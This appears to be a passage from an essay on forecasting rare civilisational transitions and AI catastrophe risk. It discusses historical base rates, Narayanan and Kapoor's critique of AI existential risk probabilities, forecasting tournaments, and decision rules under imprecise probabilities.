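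Another of his estimates, the chance that a major invention transforms society, is closer to the running question. He puts it at 14 per cent using the arithmetic mean and 9 per cent using the geometric mean. To turn that into a probability per century, a forecaster needs to know how many major inventions to expect in a century. If there were only one, the figures would stay the same, while five independent inventions would raise them to 52 and 38 per cent. He also decided for himself which past inventions had been transformative, and he may have counted some that changed society less than farming or industry did.

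Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, worked from a more uniform record. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and found 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1 per cent of the world's population. Of these, 33 were wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. Only 17 killed at least 1 per cent within a decade, and 11 of those came after 1500, which is about 2 per cent a year. Above that size, the yearly rate of events that kill at least a fraction *r* of humanity is roughly

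0.0002 / *r*.

Events that kill a tenth of humanity should therefore happen about once in 500 years, with a 5 per cent chance in the next 25. Extending the formula to events that kill half of humanity gives about 4 per cent a century, though events that large are well beyond the data.

This result also depends on choices, such as the start date. Steinhardt preferred to start in 1500 because older records are probably incomplete, and starting in AD 1 would more than halve the 2 per cent. The causes also overlap. The Taiping Rebellion appears in his data as both a war and a famine, and famine probably made the Black Death worse by weakening people beforehand. He then looked for features the causes share, such as self-replication and the ability to coordinate, and argued that AI has several of them. On that basis he added 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent for the next 25 years. He labels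 this addition as personal judgement, and it makes up two thirds of his total.

Steinhardt's data offer a small test of which measure of time to use. World output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did between AD 1 and 1900, so a constant hazard per doubling would imply far more catastrophes per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt saw no sign of such an increase. But a catastrophe is different from a transition, because a population can lose a tenth of its people and go on farming as before.

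### The case against giving a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Most of their argument would apply to any one-off event.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and a probability without an explanation isn't a reason. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can explain an estimate using past cases or a theory. If she has neither, she can only ask people to trust her judgement.

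Past cases work well for car insurance, where using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but they think human extinction from AI is too unlike anything on record. They reject the Industrial Revolution as a guide because it gives no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. This is less of a problem when estimating how often changes of that size happen. Even so, estimates for the next century ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 64 per cent depending on what was counted, a much wider spread than in car insurance.

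Theory can make up for a lack of past cases when the system is physical. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government.

That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter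 of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show whom to believe about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

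This overstates the difficulty, because if both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, of which only about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1 per cent. Exaggerated estimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but only when there are many rare events to ask about, and a civilisation-scale transition is a single event.

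Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and a widely used scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is defensible for legislators, but a forecaster who wants an accurate number has to consider errors in both directions.

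### Acting without a number

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If a precaution costs £1 billion and would save £100 billion in a transition, it pays for itself when the chance of a transition is above 1 per cent. A government that judges by expected cost and rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and one commenter similarly objected that this is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

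The reply shows that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem. But it doesn't supply evidence for any number, and a citizen who objects to a restriction can fairly ask for that evidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), partly because they make communication clearer. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, but only numbers can convey how different those chances are. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help policymakers much. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would set the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower.

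Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win competitions. Events they give a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, and a business that relied on their figures would do better than one that guessed. He sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event. He accepts that probabilities about AI are more tentative than those about elections, but still thinks a probability is the best way to express a tentative opinion. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), from the podcast Increments, disputes his arguments one by one.

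Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite Alexander's essay, largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to using these particular probabilities in policy. Samotsvety's record doesn't resolve that objection, because the team earned it on questions whose answers other people could check.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. They reported in 2023 that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve some forecasts made decades ahead. But many countries could have acquired a bomb or lost territory, which gave the researchers plenty of outcomes to score.

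In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but this doesn't show which group's estimate of extinction risk is more accurate.

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, such as when people forecast the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it cannot correct an error everyone shares, and that people in a future tournament could score well by staying close to the published medians.

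The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than the choice of who answers it. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 American college graduates gave a median chance of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and neither is much evidence about the risk of extinction.

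People can also go wrong by trying to be modest. titotal imagines asking a man who knows nothing about volcanoes how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt within 50 years. The man says 5 per cent, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 per cent.

The outcome of the next century will do little to settle whose estimate was right. If no transition happens, that favours a forecaster who said 1 per cent over one who said 30 per cent by only 0.99 to 0.70, or 1.4 to 1. If one does happen, that favours the second forecaster by 30 to 1, but the success may be luck. Forecasters who do well on elections can learn from hundreds of results. Someone can forecast elections very well and still have no special ability to judge a kind of event that nobody has been able to practise forecasting.

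### A set of priors

Alexander notes that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. He thinks one number is enough for both, which is true for a single bet. Advocates of imprecise probability think the estimates should reflect how much less we know about the second coin. They replace the single prior with a set of priors, work out the probability under each and report the lowest and the highest. The fair coin gets exactly 50 per cent, while the other might get a range as wide as 0 to 100. For the four estimates of the next transition, they would report "between 0.07 and 30 per cent".

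Such a range covers the probabilities the forecaster is unwilling to rule out. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't imply that the true value probably lies inside it or that the middle is more likely than the ends.

One way to interpret the range is through betting. Someone might bet on an event at odds that imply a 1 per cent chance, and against it at odds that imply 10 per cent, but refuse both bets at odds in between. *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains this gap differently. Anyone who offers a bet may know something the other person doesn't, so even a person with a definite belief has reason to be cautious.

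Choosing an action from a range of probabilities requires a decision rule. In the table, a government chooses how far to prepare for a transition. Doing nothing costs nothing now and 20 units if a transition comes. Modest preparation costs 0.2 units now and 10 if a transition comes, and full preparation costs 2 now and 2 if it comes.

| Choice | Expected loss at 0.07% | At 1.4% | At 8.2% | At 30% | Greatest regret |
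|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 6.00 | 3.40 |
| Modest preparation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Full preparation | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 2.60 | 1.99 |

A government does nothing if it uses the geometric mean, 1.4 per cent, and makes modest preparations if it uses the arithmetic mean, 8.2 per cent. Under maximin expected utility, it picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of priors is highest, which here is full preparation. Under minimax regret, it compares each option with the best available under each prior and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here is modest preparation.

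A weakness of maximin is that only the most pessimistic prior affects the decision. Whoever included the 30 per cent estimate in the set has in effect chosen the policy, without anyone having to say how plausible that estimate was.

In robust choice, the decision-maker sets a limit on acceptable losses and looks for options that stay within it under every prior. With a limit of four units, both kinds of preparation pass and doing nothing fails. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Neither kind of preparation in the table meets that second condition, since both add more losses than they prevent when the probability is close to zero. A commenter added that policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high.

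Another objection is that wide sets of priors respond slowly to evidence, or not at all. In Davidson's method, the number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how firmly a forecaster holds to her starting probability. If she starts at a half and *v* is 1, 250 years of failure lower her estimate to 1 in 252. If *v* is 1,000, her estimate is still 44 per cent. A set with no upper limit on *v* always contains some prior that has barely moved, so the top of the range stays at a half however long the record gets.

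She can cap *v*, or drop any prior that made the record extremely improbable. When *v* is 1,000, the chance of 250 failures in a row is below 1 in 10⁶⁰, so little is lost by dropping that prior. But the estimates that matter here are harder to discard. With a constant hazard of 30 per cent a century, there would be a 41 per cent chance of no further transition in the 250 years since industry began. That is too likely an outcome to rule out the estimate, and choosing a cut-off strict enough to exclude it would be another judgement.

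A range is most useful when the same decision is best throughout it. If she were sure the chance of a transition was between 3 and 20 per cent, the government in the table could make modest preparations without a more exact estimate. Between 0.07 and 30 per cent, the best choice changes twice, at 2 and 22.5 per cent. She could then stop refining the average and ask whether the probability is below 2 per cent, above 22.5 per cent or somewhere in between. If she can't say, the government has to weigh the estimates or choose a rule such as minimax regret, and it should tell people which it has done.
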